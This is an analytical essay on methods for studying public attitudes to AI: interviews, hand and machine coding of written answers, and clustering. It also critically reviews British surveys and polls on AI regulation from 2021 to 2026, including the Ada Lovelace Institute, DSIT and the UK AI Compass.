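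Such a study is much better at showing what reasons people have, because one interview is enough to show that a concern exists. For example, a corporate manager worried that "someone might upload confidential company data" to an AI tool. That is a different problem from a technology company collecting its customers' data, and a privacy law aimed at that collection might do nothing about such uploads.

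Researchers can also use interviews to learn the words people use, which helps them write better questions. The written answers are less reliable for this when the questionnaire has supplied the vocabulary. For example, "brain rot" appears among the written fears, but respondents had just seen the phrase on the list of worries.

Small studies can also suggest explanations for other researchers to test. Mallouhy proposes that people trust AI in education because mistakes there are easy to reverse. A researcher with a larger sample could describe the same tool to everyone, randomly vary whether a person can correct its errors in time, and measure whether trust changes.

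A small study cannot show that a view is absent. If 5% of the public held some opinion and would mention it when interviewed, there would be a 49% chance that none of 14 randomly chosen interviewees mentioned it (0.95 to the 14th power).

### Coding written answers by hand

Written answers let researchers collect reasons from far more people than they could interview, but someone has to sort the answers. Lewis and colleagues did this by hand for their British survey on AI in pathology, which they ran on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their two open questions drew nearly 3,000 answers. One researcher read the answers repeatedly, labelled the ideas, grouped the labels into themes, and then revised the themes by comparing them with the answers.

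Many respondents accepted AI as an aid, "so long as the final decision is always made by a qualified human", as one put it. The second open question was about using patients' health data and tissue images to develop AI. Respondents asked for independent security audits, and one wanted "large fines" for organisations that misused the images. They mainly distrusted companies. In the closed questions, too, 84% supported the use of their de-identified health data by public bodies outside the National Health Service, such as universities, compared with 57% for private research companies. Unlike these percentages, the written answers showed which penalties and checks might reassure people.

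Lewis and colleagues report that misuse of data was the barrier to support mentioned most often, but they don't publish counts for the themes. The coder had expertise in pathology research and discussed the interpretation with two health psychologists from outside that field. Such discussion can correct a one-sided reading, but it doesn't show whether a second coder would also have found misuse to be the most common concern.

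Only a second, independent coder could show that, and agreement between coders depends heavily on the material. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) used about 5,000 German answers on why people take part in surveys. Two researchers had coded them with a kappa of 0.91, but the answers were short and usually gave a single reason. People writing about AI and their medical records tend to raise several points, so agreement would probably be lower.

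The pathology team also did not compare what men and women wrote. In their survey, 27% of men but only 17% of women supported every proposed use of AI in diagnosis, including diagnosis by AI alone. They write that their data cannot explain this gap, but they had thousands of written answers and knew the writers' gender. Comparing the answers might have suggested a cause, though it would not have proved one.

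### Grouping answers by similarity

Software can group answers without a codebook. Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026) did this in *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, using answers from 275 Australians recruited through Prolific and social media. The survey had eight open questions.

Their software first converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then applied a method called K-means, which works as follows:

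1. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, K, and the program places K centres among the answers.
2. The program assigns each answer to the nearest centre.
3. It moves each centre to the average position of its answers, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the clusters stop changing.

The aim is to make the following total as small as possible:

total = sum over all answers of (distance from the answer to the centre of its cluster)²

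Zhou and colleagues set K at nine for every question, which produced 72 clusters averaging at most about 30 answers each. They read the clusters and combined them into broader themes. For the three general questions about AI in healthcare, the themes were safety and governance, human oversight, efficiency, and human connection.

The choice of nine matters because K-means always returns as many clusters as the researcher requests, whether or not the answers fall naturally into that many groups. Suppose some respondents want a doctor to check AI's work and others want to be able to sue when it goes wrong. Both might end up under "accountability" if there are few clusters, but more clusters might separate them and show a policymaker that one group wants prevention and the other wants compensation. The total above can't show how many clusters to use, because the best achievable total never rises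 as clusters are added and reaches zero once every answer has its own cluster.

A sensible check is to repeat the analysis with, say, six and 12 clusters and different starting centres, and keep only the themes that appear each time. Researchers should also read a random selection of answers from each cluster, because K-means puts each answer in one cluster even if it makes two points, and embeddings can place "I trust AI" close to "I don't trust AI" because the subject is the same. Zhou and colleagues report no results for other values of K and don't list the clusters or their sizes. Their themes are broad enough that they would probably still appear with a different K, but they aren't a sound basis for estimating how common each concern is.

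The main finding about safeguards doesn't depend on the clusters. On the closed questions, 91% of respondents agreed that clinicians should remain responsible for the accuracy of AI's output, 88% would be more comfortable if their doctor reviewed AI-written summaries first, and 87% expected to be told how to raise concerns. The written answers are consistent with this. One respondent, for example, wanted summaries only "if the doctor reviews them before they are available to the patient". But Zhou and colleagues use that remark and two similar ones both to explain why trust in AI was moderate and to show what would make AI safer, and the same remarks can't count as separate evidence for each.

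Respondents to the survey also read two summaries of a simulated medical consultation, one by GPT-4 and one by a doctor, without knowing which was which. Most (71%) preferred the AI's summary, and 62% found it more empathetic. Only 54% correctly identified it as the AI's, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Because the test used a single pair of summaries, the preference may reflect those two texts more than a general difference between AI and doctors. Still, patients who want a doctor to check AI's work may be unable to tell when they are reading it, which strengthens the case for labels. However, labels could reduce trust, since 42% said they would trust a summary less if they suspected it was AI-generated.

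### Coding with a language model

A language model can apply a codebook to thousands of answers, and governments have started using AI to help sort consultation responses. PRISM, a large survey described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), offers a good test of this approach. The researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking Prolific workers in November and December 2023. The 75 countries often mentioned in descriptions of PRISM are participants' countries of birth, and the sample skews white, Western and educated. Each participant wrote a few sentences instructing an AI language model how to behave.

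Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed these instructions in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached a quarter. Many people wanted models to admit uncertainty: "If you do not know an answer, don't make one up". But people had different ideas of truth. Some wanted expert sources, some wanted all sides presented, and others wanted facts even when unpopular. A rule that AI must be "truthful" would therefore attract wide support at first, but would lose some of it once the term was defined.

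Guardrails within the models, meaning limits on what they will say or do, were more divisive. Of the 162 people who mentioned guardrails, 106 wanted them, 38 rejected them and 18 had mixed views. Opponents spoke of censorship and "watered down" answers, and one described a model that refused to help rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Only 11% of the sample mentioned guardrails, but the rest weren't necessarily indifferent. Participants were asked how AI should behave, not what the law should require, so even opponents of guardrails might support other kinds of regulation.

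Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale first had a language model build a codebook as it read the answers. The early codes were useful, but as the model read more, the codes became too broad or repeated one another, and the model rarely corrected them. The researchers then adapted an existing list of values. One researcher coded all the answers, a second person independently coded a 10% sample, and a language model separately coded all the answers.

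The two human coders agreed with a kappa of 0.49. Agreement between human and model was 0.55 on the same sample and 0.51 across all the answers. All three figures fall below the 0.6 or 0.7 that many researchers want. The human coders mostly disagreed about what certain codes meant, such as one that combined helpfulness, friendship and love. The first coder had seen the model's labels before coding the full set, which may have raised agreement with the model. The second coder had not seen them, so 0.49 is the better check of the coding. The 49% for truthfulness is best read as about half of the answers, as judged by one person.

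The model applied codes more freely than the human did, which inflated its counts. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that labelling errors of this sort carry through into later statistics and can bias a study's conclusions. If researchers know the error rates, they can correct a percentage:

true share = (model's share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

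The hit rate is the share of relevant answers that the model marks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of irrelevant answers that it marks. Suppose a model marks 26% of answers as calling for regulation. If it marks 90% of the answers that do call for regulation and 10% of those that don't, the true share is (0.26 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 20%.

Researchers can estimate those rates with a human audit. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), two people refined a codebook together on practice answers, then separately coded 200 new ones without seeing the model's labels. The researchers drew half of the 200 at random and chose the other half partly by the model's own labels. Because that choice can inflate agreement, they also reported the random half alone. In that half, kappa was 0.80 between the two people, and 0.71 and 0.66 between the model and each of them. The audit was small, so the 95%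 range around the 0.71 was wide, from 0.39 to 0.93.

Models still need an audit when they give consistent codes, because those codes can be wrong. Von der Heyde and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave almost identical codes on a second run, but its accuracy was only about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives every category equal weight. Training on about 4,000 human-coded answers raised this to 0.87. Without that training, the model was especially poor at recognising people who gave no reason. In a survey on AI policy, the same mistake could make the public look more opinionated than it is. Using several models doesn't remove the need for an audit either. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three models coded students' written answers and fully agreed on 59% of them, but the researchers caution that models can agree with one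 another and still differ from human judgement.

Newer models do better. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the coding from 14 political science papers with 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers. Recent models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and the texts that were hard for people were also hard for the models. Clearer codebooks reduced disagreement among both people and capable models. For a project like the PRISM analysis, where the two human coders often disagreed, better definitions might therefore help more than a better model.

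Researchers should also check the wording of the instructions they give the model. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes giving a model several prompts with the same meaning and measuring how often its labels stay the same. Without such a check, researchers can choose, perhaps unintentionally, the wording that gives the most striking result. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) cites a replication of 37 coding tasks from 21 published social science studies, in which a few rewordings were enough to make any result statistically significant. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the prompt before they see the results and publishing what happens when they reword it.

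## Britain's repeated national surveys, 2021 to 2025

Repeating a survey shows whether opinion is changing. Britain has two repeated surveys on AI. The government began one in late 2021, and the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute began the other in 2022. The Ada Lovelace Institute studies how data and AI affect society, and the Alan Turing Institute is the national institute for data science and AI. Both surveys rely mainly on closed questions, and most of the related qualitative work was done in separate studies with different participants.

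### Seventeen uses of AI, then eight

For the institutes' first survey, the polling company Kantar questioned 4,010 adults in Great Britain in November and December 2022. It drew them at random from a panel it had also recruited by random sampling. Kantar interviewed 252 by telephone because they did not use the internet or preferred to talk. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks into the fieldwork, so the results largely describe opinion before the surge of interest in generative AI.

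*How do people feel about AI?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, asked about 17 specific uses of AI instead of AI in general, because the term is hard to define and few people understand it well. In a 2022 government survey, only 13% said they could explain it fully. A general question would have combined opinions about very different technologies, since one person might think of a robot vacuum cleaner and another of an autonomous weapon, both of which were on the list. Respondents read a description of each use before rating how beneficial and how concerning it was. Nine in ten thought AI that detects cancer risk was beneficial, while 71% were concerned about autonomous weapons.

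Seventeen uses were too many for one questionnaire, so each person answered questions about nine. This kept the average questionnaire to 20 minutes, but it meant only about half the sample rated each of the less familiar uses, such as AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits.

For the second survey, the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) invited 5,650 members of its own randomly recruited panel. Of these, 3,513 took part between 25 October and 24 November 2024, including 222 by telephone. The 62% response rate is high, but it doesn't count people who had refused to join the panel. The researchers cut the list to eight uses, including two new ones, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and chatbots for mental health. Everyone rated all eight, which kept the number of answers from small groups as high as possible.

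### What changed between the two surveys

The second report, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*, records little change in how beneficial people thought most uses were, but more concern about all six uses covered by both surveys. The table shows some of the figures that appear in both reports.

| Answer | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI assessing welfare eligibility | 44% | 59% |
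| Concerned about driverless cars | 72% | 75% |
| Ticked overreliance on technology as a worry about cancer detection | 56% | 64% |
| Ticked the sharing of personal information as a worry about police facial recognition | 38% | 56% |
| Ticked laws and regulations as something that would make them more comfortable with AI | 62% | 72% |
| Ticked a way to appeal against AI decisions | 59% | 65% |

The most striking rise in concern was about welfare assessment. Respondents' main worries were that officials would rely too heavily on the technology (60%), that it would not account for individual circumstances (60%) and that nobody could see how it reached decisions (54%). Yet only 18% had heard of this use, and awareness had hardly changed since 2022. Most respondents were therefore reacting to the researchers' description, and few can have become more worried because of something they had read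 about welfare algorithms. Worsening attitudes to AI in general, or to the benefits system, seem a more likely cause.

Sampling error would usually shift the welfare figure by about 3 points between the surveys, or somewhat more after weighting, so it cannot explain a rise of 15. But the surveys used different panels from different companies, and the researchers did not follow the same individuals. The second survey also added Northern Ireland and recruited extra people from certain groups. Weighting corrects for some of these differences, but perhaps not all, so the Ada Lovelace Institute calls the comparisons "indicative of trends, and not conclusive evidence of changes over time".

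There is also reason for caution about the last four rows of the table, which come from questions that let people tick as many answers as they liked. All four figures rose, but the 2024 respondents may simply have ticked more boxes, perhaps because they had fewer uses of AI to get through. That would inflate the figure for laws along with the other three, but it would not explain the first two rows, where people rated their concern on a scale. The institute has published the data, so another researcher could check by comparing the average number of boxes ticked in each survey.

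### Police facial recognition and the 198 Black respondents

In the 2024 survey, 91% of people thought police use of facial recognition was beneficial and 39% were concerned about it. Those figures add up to 130%, so at least 30% held both views. They would have had to choose between them if the survey had asked a single for-or-against question.

Concern was higher among Black respondents (57%) and Asian respondents (52%). The first survey could not have shown this reliably because it included only 90 Black people, about half of whom would have been asked about police use. For the second survey, the institute wanted at least 380 respondents from each group. It assessed nine survey providers and chose the one best able to reach enough people, but that company's panel had only 353 Black members. NatCen invited all of them, and 198 took part.

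For the 57% figure, the formula for the margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 198) = 0.069

or about 7 percentage points, a range of roughly 50% to 64%. Weighting probably widens this to 8 or 9 points, but the whole range would still lie above the 39% for the general public. The sample is too small to show that Black people are more concerned than Asian people, because a gap of 5 points could easily arise by chance. It also cannot show differences within either group, such as between people of Bangladeshi and Chinese background.

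Black respondents were not more negative about AI in general. Eighty percent of them considered general-purpose chatbots beneficial, compared with 63% of the public. For most of the technologies, being Black had no statistically significant link to seeing more harm than benefit after controlling for income, education and other characteristics. Low income predicted unfavourable views more consistently.

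The main text of the report is the more reliable source for the facial recognition results, because the executive summary and the appendix each contain an error. The executive summary says that 66% of Black people worry about false accusations, but in the detailed results 66% worry about overreliance on technology and 62% about false accusations. The appendix appears to be missing a row, which misaligns the percentages below it, so it shows 66% of the public expecting facial recognition to discriminate less than the police do. In the main text, 66% is the share expecting greater accuracy. The figure for less discrimination is probably 46%, so the appendix probably overstates how many people expect the technology to be fairer than the police.

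### What the 72% measures

The most widely quoted result is that 72% of people would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it, up from 62% in the first survey. Computer Weekly reported these findings under the headline *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*, and the first Ada Lovelace and Turing report introduced the 62% figure by stating that a majority of people in Britain support regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release for the second survey, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), is closer to the question, which was about comfort.

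The researchers asked people what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with AI, and offered a list of answers. "Laws and regulations" was the most popular, chosen by 72%, ahead of a right of appeal (65%) and information about how an AI system reached its decision (61%). NatCen reports that people across the political spectrum chose it. Someone who did so might still think that a new law would cost too much or slow down useful technology, or might have meant better enforcement of existing laws on data protection or discrimination. The 28% who didn't choose it don't necessarily oppose regulation, since some may already be comfortable with AI and others may doubt that any law would work.

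Another question in the survey gives better evidence of support for regulation. When asked about powers over AI, some 88% thought it important that the government or independent regulators, and not only private companies, could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm. This is a specific power that regulators in Britain mostly lacked outside fields such as medical devices. But the question did not mention any drawbacks, and few people would want a seriously harmful product to stay on sale.

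The survey was less clear about who should be most responsible for the safe use of AI. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 58% chose an independent regulator while 58% chose the companies developing it. The executive summary reports this as 58% wanting "both", but the share who chose both could be as low as 16%. People aged 18 to 44 preferred companies and those over 55 preferred a regulator.

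### One poll and three figures of 89%

In late 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute commissioned another poll, of 1,928 adults, that covered only regulation. Its best-known figure is 89%, but accounts differ about what those respondents supported. The institute's press release, reproduced in Mr Branding's *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025), reports 89% support for an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* similarly reports the figure as support for independent oversight.

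Imogen Parker, an associate director at the institute, sets the results out item by item. In her account, Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, the same percentage appears three times:

- 89% agreed that companies should not release AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down.
- 89% said it was important that AI is regulated independently, and only 1% said it was not at all important.
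- 89% wanted the government or regulators to have the power to halt the use and distribution of AI tools found to cause harm.

The press release seems to have merged the second and third items. The merged version overstates the separate answers, because Britain already has independent regulators for data protection, medicines and finance. A person who wants those regulators to oversee AI would call independent regulation important without wanting a new body. The safest description is that 89% consider it important for AI to be regulated independently.

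The first item mentions a drawback, so it is more useful than the 2024 survey's question about powers. However, the drawback is only a delay, and "proved safe" is an attractive but undefined standard. The result for a statement in the opposite direction is more convincing. Only 38% agreed that Britain must keep up with other countries on AI even if this means lighter rules. People's tendency to agree with whatever they read should have raised that figure, so support for competing through lighter rules looks limited.

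The poll also found that 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs before the public's when regulating AI. This may explain why the word "independent" matters to people, since an independent regulator appeals to those who trust neither technology companies nor ministers. In the same month that the institute published these results, YouGov collected answers for Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights' *UK Compass*, a campaign-oriented study that tested messages about AI.

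### What the qualitative work added

The 2024 survey was part of Public Voices in AI, a publicly funded programme meant to bring neglected groups into decisions about AI. The programme also produced a framework and workbook to help organisations include the public in their work on AI. The survey gave respondents few chances to answer in their own words. They could write in a benefit or worry that was missing from the lists, but for most uses of AI only 2% or 3% wrote in a benefit.

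In March 2025, the same month as the survey results, the Ada Lovelace Institute published a separate community study, *Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025). O'Keeffe examined what people in several British communities expect of AI and how where they live affects those expectations. She believed it was the first study to do so. She considered what people mean by "good" before asking whether AI serves the public good.

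That order deals with a weakness in the survey. The 47% who rated AI for welfare assessment as beneficial did not have to say who would benefit. The most common specific benefits were faster decisions, which help claimants, and lower staff costs, which mainly help the taxpayer. A claimant and a taxpayer could therefore both tick "beneficial" but disagree about almost every decision on how to run the system.

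A study of particular places can also help explain regional differences that a national survey only detects. In Northern Ireland, 48% of respondents wanted an oversight committee with citizen involvement to be responsible for AI safety, compared with 30% in England. The survey had 156 respondents in Northern Ireland, so the margin of error there is at least 8 points, but the gap is 18 points. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that people in Northern Ireland may know more about citizens' assemblies or trust other bodies less. Discussions with people there could help researchers decide between those explanations.

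The institute later synthesised its research on AI in the public sector. According to Global Government Forum's *License to build*, this synthesis from June 2025 used four surveys of about 16,000 people and qualitative studies with 400. It combined the two kinds of evidence at the last possible stage. It can show that themes recur across methods, but, unlike in the Australian focus groups, the people who explained their reasoning were generally not the people who answered the surveys.

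### The government's tracker

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit, set up the official tracker. The unit later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) covers the fourth wave and lists the earlier ones.

| Wave | Online fieldwork | Online interviews | Telephone interviews |
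|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November–December 2021 | 4,250 | 200 |
| 2 | June–July 2022 | 4,320 | 200 |
| 3 | August 2023 | 4,225 | 209 |
| 4 | July–August 2024 | 4,947 | about 200 |

The telephone interviews cover people who make very little use of digital technology and whom an online panel would miss. DSIT reports their answers separately. Telephone and online respondents have similar views of AI's effect on society, with 43% of each group expecting a positive effect and about a third a negative one. They differ on how AI will affect them personally. Among telephone respondents, 51% expect a negative effect and 17% a positive one, compared with 29% and 39% of online respondents.

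Reporting the telephone group separately is sensible, because a minister who read only a combined average would miss its more negative views. The first Public Engagement Survey, a separate official survey by DSIT (2026), found that 5% of adults had not used the internet in the previous three months. If the telephone group represents about that share of the population, including it would raise the negative figure only from 29% to 30%.

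The tracker's clearest open question is about data rather than AI. Respondents first say whether they have recently noticed a news story about how organisations use data. Those who have are asked to describe it, and researchers code the descriptions. In 2024, 44% said they had noticed a story, but 52% of them could not remember what it was about. So only about 21% of adults could describe one, compared with about 31% the year before. Some of those who gave no description may just not have wanted to type an answer. Even so, the open question shows how much the yes answers alone can overstate what people know.

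DSIT reports that people associate mostly negative ideas with the term "AI", yet in the ratings more people expected AI to have a positive effect on society than a negative one. Both results could be right, because a first association probably reflects what people have heard most about, whereas giving a rating requires them to weigh everything up. The report also includes extracts from social media, which range from posts about AI's use in cancer detection to warnings about the end of civilisation. These show what was circulating in 2024, but many came from news organisations, and they cannot explain what respondents were thinking.

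The tracker includes little on whether AI needs new laws. In one question, people rank the areas where governments should manage AI carefully, and the results show the share who put each area in their top three. In 2024 the leading answers were healthcare (29%), the military (26%) and banking and finance (25%). Healthcare, policing and social care had fallen since 2022, which DSIT suggests may reflect growing confidence in the governance of AI in those services. A top-three ranking can't show this, because when more people choose banking or self-driving cars, as they did, other areas must fall even if people are just as worried about them as before.

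### How ministers used the results

Officials have described the tracker's importance to policy only in general terms. CDEI's *The tide is changing* (2023) said that the tracker's findings would continue to "underpin the government's approach to AI and data". A year later Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, wrote in the foreword to the fourth wave that the results would continue to shape that approach. Neither the paper nor the foreword names a decision that the survey changed.

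To inform the government's 2023 White Paper on AI regulation, CDEI commissioned BritainThinks, a research company, to hold focus groups and run a poll on what the public expected of AI governance. The company tested three principles (transparency, fairness and accountability) on five practical uses of AI. All three appear in the White Paper, but officials had chosen them before the public took part. The research could therefore show what people understood by each principle but was unlikely to produce a new one. The White Paper left existing regulators to apply its principles without a new law.

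Clark linked the tracker to the National Data Library, a project meant to make better use of data held by public bodies. She wrote that the findings would help such initiatives match public values. The most relevant finding came from scenarios in which an organisation wanted to share people's data. Respondents cared most about which organisations were involved, and less about the purpose and the safeguards. They preferred scenarios involving the National Health Service to those involving large technology companies.

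In the Ada Lovelace survey, 83% of respondents were concerned about public bodies sharing data about them with private companies to train AI. Together, these results suggest that who may use the library could affect public acceptance more than its technical protections do. But safeguards may have counted for little because they are hard to judge from a short description. Focus groups are well suited to testing this, since a moderator can explain a safeguard and then ask whether it changes anyone's mind.

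### Distrust as a reason for law or an obstacle to adoption

By 2025 few people disputed that much of the British public distrusted AI and the companies behind it, but there was disagreement about what to do. Nuala Polo, who leads UK policy work at the Ada Lovelace Institute, argued that the government's plans for AI depend on public trust, and that people who don't feel protected are less likely to adopt new technology. The institute therefore wants binding rules and an independent regulator.

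The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, has the same worry about adoption. For its *What the UK thinks about AI*, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 3,727 adults between 30 May and 4 June 2025. The institute's *Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk* (2025) reports that 39% saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity. Asked about the main barrier to using AI, 38% named a lack of trust in what it produces, the most common answer.

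The recommendations, however, lean towards training and public outreach. The Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of the study, *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*, says that governments should make sure AI is safe, but that they also have a legitimate role in "building healthy public attitudes". The Ada Lovelace Institute sees distrust mostly as a reasonable response to weak protection, while the Tony Blair Institute treats more of it as something that familiarity could reduce.

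Its main evidence is that 56% of people who had never used AI saw it as a risk, compared with 26% of those who used it every week. If using AI makes people worry less, training should help. But people who already like AI are also more likely to try it, which would produce the same gap even if using it changed nobody's mind. The Ada Lovelace survey gives some reason to doubt that familiarity reduces worry. For six of the eight uses, people who had heard of the technology were more likely to think its benefits outweighed their concerns, but this was not true of general-purpose chatbots or police facial recognition. This doesn't refute the argument, because having heard of a chatbot is a much weaker measure of experience than using one every week.

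The Ada Lovelace Institute's argument also has a gap, because the 72% who say laws would make them more comfortable are predicting their reaction to laws that don't yet exist. In the government's data-sharing scenarios, where people reacted to specific proposals, safeguards mattered less than who was involved. A law might therefore increase trust less than people expect. Researchers could test this more fairly by describing the same welfare system to everyone, telling a random half that a regulator can fine the operator and order it to stop, and seeing whether that half is more willing to accept the system's decisions. They could also run a similar trial that offers free training to a random half of non-users.

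Neither a law nor training is likely to win over everyone. In DSIT's 2025–26 survey, the most common reason non-users gave for avoiding AI was that they preferred to do things without it (44%). About a third were worried about privacy or security, which a law might address, and another third felt they didn't know enough, which training might address. Many of those who prefer to do without AI may simply not want it, which would be a problem for the government's growth plans but wouldn't mean they had misunderstood it.

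### The promised AI bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning, it moved slowly. In early 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". By March the Ada Lovelace Institute was complaining of repeated delays to a consultation on the planned bill. A witness told Parliament that the consultation was rumoured to have slipped into the new year, and that ministers had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

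In early December 2025 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that she would not bring in a "big all-encompassing bill" and preferred to find particular areas that needed regulation. Eighteen months after the election, the government had still not proposed a bill. The Ada Lovelace Institute published its poll a day after Kendall's remarks (Hersey, 2025, *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*). Parker called the gap between the government's priorities and the public's "a severe misalignment".

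The polls show that the public wants more control over AI than the government was offering, but they are weaker evidence for the bill Labour had promised, which would have covered a few companies building the most advanced models. The 2024 survey was mostly about how organisations such as benefits offices, police forces and banks use AI, and many of those systems would probably have fallen outside the bill. Rules for particular areas, which Kendall said she preferred, could address concerns about these uses more directly if the government made them. By December 2025 it was consulting on a legal framework for police use of biometrics, including facial recognition. Parker attributes this to police forces' reluctance to use newer systems without clear rules, and does not mention public concern as the cause.

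Kendall's department, DSIT, has since published the most direct evidence of support for legislation. Between November 2025 and March 2026, it surveyed 30,698 people aged 16 and over at randomly chosen addresses. 59% of respondents strongly agreed and 21% tended to agree that government legislation was needed to make AI systems safer. Similar majorities wanted legislation to make AI development more transparent (78%), to reduce bias (71%) and to stop AI from replacing jobs (71%).

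These questions are about legislation itself, so they avoid the ambiguity of the 72% figure. However, only about 21% of adults at the chosen addresses took part, and respondents rated how far they agreed that legislation was needed, a format that encourages people to say yes. A bias large enough to make a minority look like 80% is implausible. But the four statements are equally compatible with a single AI act, a series of narrower laws or an extension of existing ones, so Parker and Kendall could each cite the results in support of their own position.

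## The UK AI Compass: a survey, focus groups and message tests combined

Daniel Stone runs Diffusion, a "research-led strategy practice" that works with governments, foundations, advocacy groups and companies. In June 2026 he published a study with two aims: to measure what the British public thinks about AI, and to find words that would win support for regulating it. Stone (2026), in *The UK AI Compass*, combined five instruments:

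- **A questionnaire.** YouGov put it to 2,911 adults on its online panel between 27 November and 19 December 2025. The sample included extra Black and Asian respondents and extra voters in closely fought constituencies.
- **An open-ended question.** The same people described AI in their own words, as if to a friend who knew little about it.
- **A dial test.** They listened to five short messages about AI policy and moved a slider to show how persuasive each was, moment by moment.
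- **Randomised wording.** Different respondents saw different versions of the same question.
- **Focus groups.** In April 2026, Stone moderated five two-hour online discussions with 48 people in total.

The discussions came after the survey, and Stone used the survey results to decide whom to invite. The design is therefore mainly explanatory sequential, like that of the Australian study of medical AI.

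### Sorting the public into six mindsets

Stone organises most of his results by segmentation, which means dividing people into groups by their attitudes and not by traits such as age or region. He used latent class analysis. This method assumes that the population contains a set number of hidden groups, and that within each group a person's answer to one question doesn't help to predict the answer to another. A program then estimates the size of each group and how likely its members are to give each answer. It looks for the values that make the actual answers most probable, where

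P(one person's answers) = sum over groups of [group's share × P(answer 1 in that group) × P(answer 2 in that group) × …]

The same multiplication shows which group a person probably belongs to. Stone's "Alarmed Populists" make up 19.5% of the public, and 89% of them say AI is developing too fast. His "Market Optimists" make up 16.3%, and 28% of them say so. Multiplying each group's two percentages gives 0.174 and 0.046, so someone who says "too fast" is about four times as likely to be an Alarmed Populist as a Market Optimist. If that person is also concerned about AI's future, as 97% of Alarmed Populists and 27% of Market Optimists are, the odds rise to about 14 to 1.

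| Mindset | Share of public | Concerned about AI's future | Have used an AI tool | Chose "strong laws" | Against sharing health records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 83% | 31% | 90% | 47% |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 97% | 52% | 96% | 69% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 81% | 82% | 94% | 50% |
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 27% | 81% | 69% | 24% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 46% | 83% | 74% | 42% |
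| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 62% | 44% | 73% | 50% |

The researcher has to choose the number of groups. Adding groups always improves the fit, so analysts often use a score called the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra complexity:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of quantities the model estimates, n is the number of respondents, and L is the probability that the model gives to the actual answers. A lower score is better. Stone chose six groups by BIC and by how easy the groups were to interpret, but he doesn't publish the scores for five or seven groups. He had already surveyed 1,400 Californians for TechEquity's *California AI Compass* (2025), which an American advocacy group commissioned, and he kept the mindsets from that study but split one of them in two. Another analyst with the same answers might reasonably have grouped the respondents differently.

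Stone argues that the mindsets predict policy views, voting and reactions to messages better than any single demographic trait. This is a weak test, at least for policy views and reactions to messages, because he built the mindsets from people's concern, excitement and trust, and from their views on AI's pace and who gains from it. Mindsets built that way were almost certain to predict other opinions about AI better than age or sex does. A harder test would be whether they predict support for a law better than a single question about how worried people are.

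### What the survey found

Of the respondents, 69% were more concerned than excited about AI's future, and 19% were more excited. When they had to choose between two statements, 85% preferred strong laws and 10% preferred to trust companies. Yet 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, including 48% who did not trust it at all. Independent regulators were more popular, with favourable ratings 26 points ahead of unfavourable ones.

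Health records divided people more evenly: 48% opposed letting the National Health Service share anonymised records for AI research, and 41% supported it. Opponents also felt more strongly, with 27% strongly against and 11% strongly in favour. The size of the gap is uncertain because a later chart in Stone's report shows opponents ahead by 13 points, not seven, on what appears to be the same question.

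Stone also rejects the idea that people worry about AI because they don't understand it. His best evidence is the Pragmatic Sceptics, who use AI heavily and still worry. But people who had used AI were nearly three times as likely to be excited about it as those who hadn't (31% compared with 11%). His "AI Literacy Index" is weaker evidence than he suggests. He says it measures demonstrated understanding, but his methods section describes nine ratings of familiarity, modelled partly on self-rating scales.

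### The 68% and the remarks beside it

When the survey asked who would benefit most from advances in AI, 68% chose the wealthiest households and corporations, 10% chose working people and the middle class, and 22% were not sure. Stone quotes three focus-group participants alongside these figures. Kirstie, a parent in the East Midlands, expected companies to make people dependent on AI and then "cut corners so they don't have to pay anyone's salaries". Stephen, a retiree, said that "the 1% control the 99%". Mira, when asked who would benefit, said "Not us. Just the billionaires." Stone concludes that this belief is so widespread that participants in every group voiced it unprompted.

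Kirstie's remark gives a reason, which the percentage can't, and it goes further than the survey question. Someone who expects AI to make everyone better off, but the rich most of all, would have given the same answer as Kirstie. The remarks show one belief behind the 68%, but not how many of them hold it.

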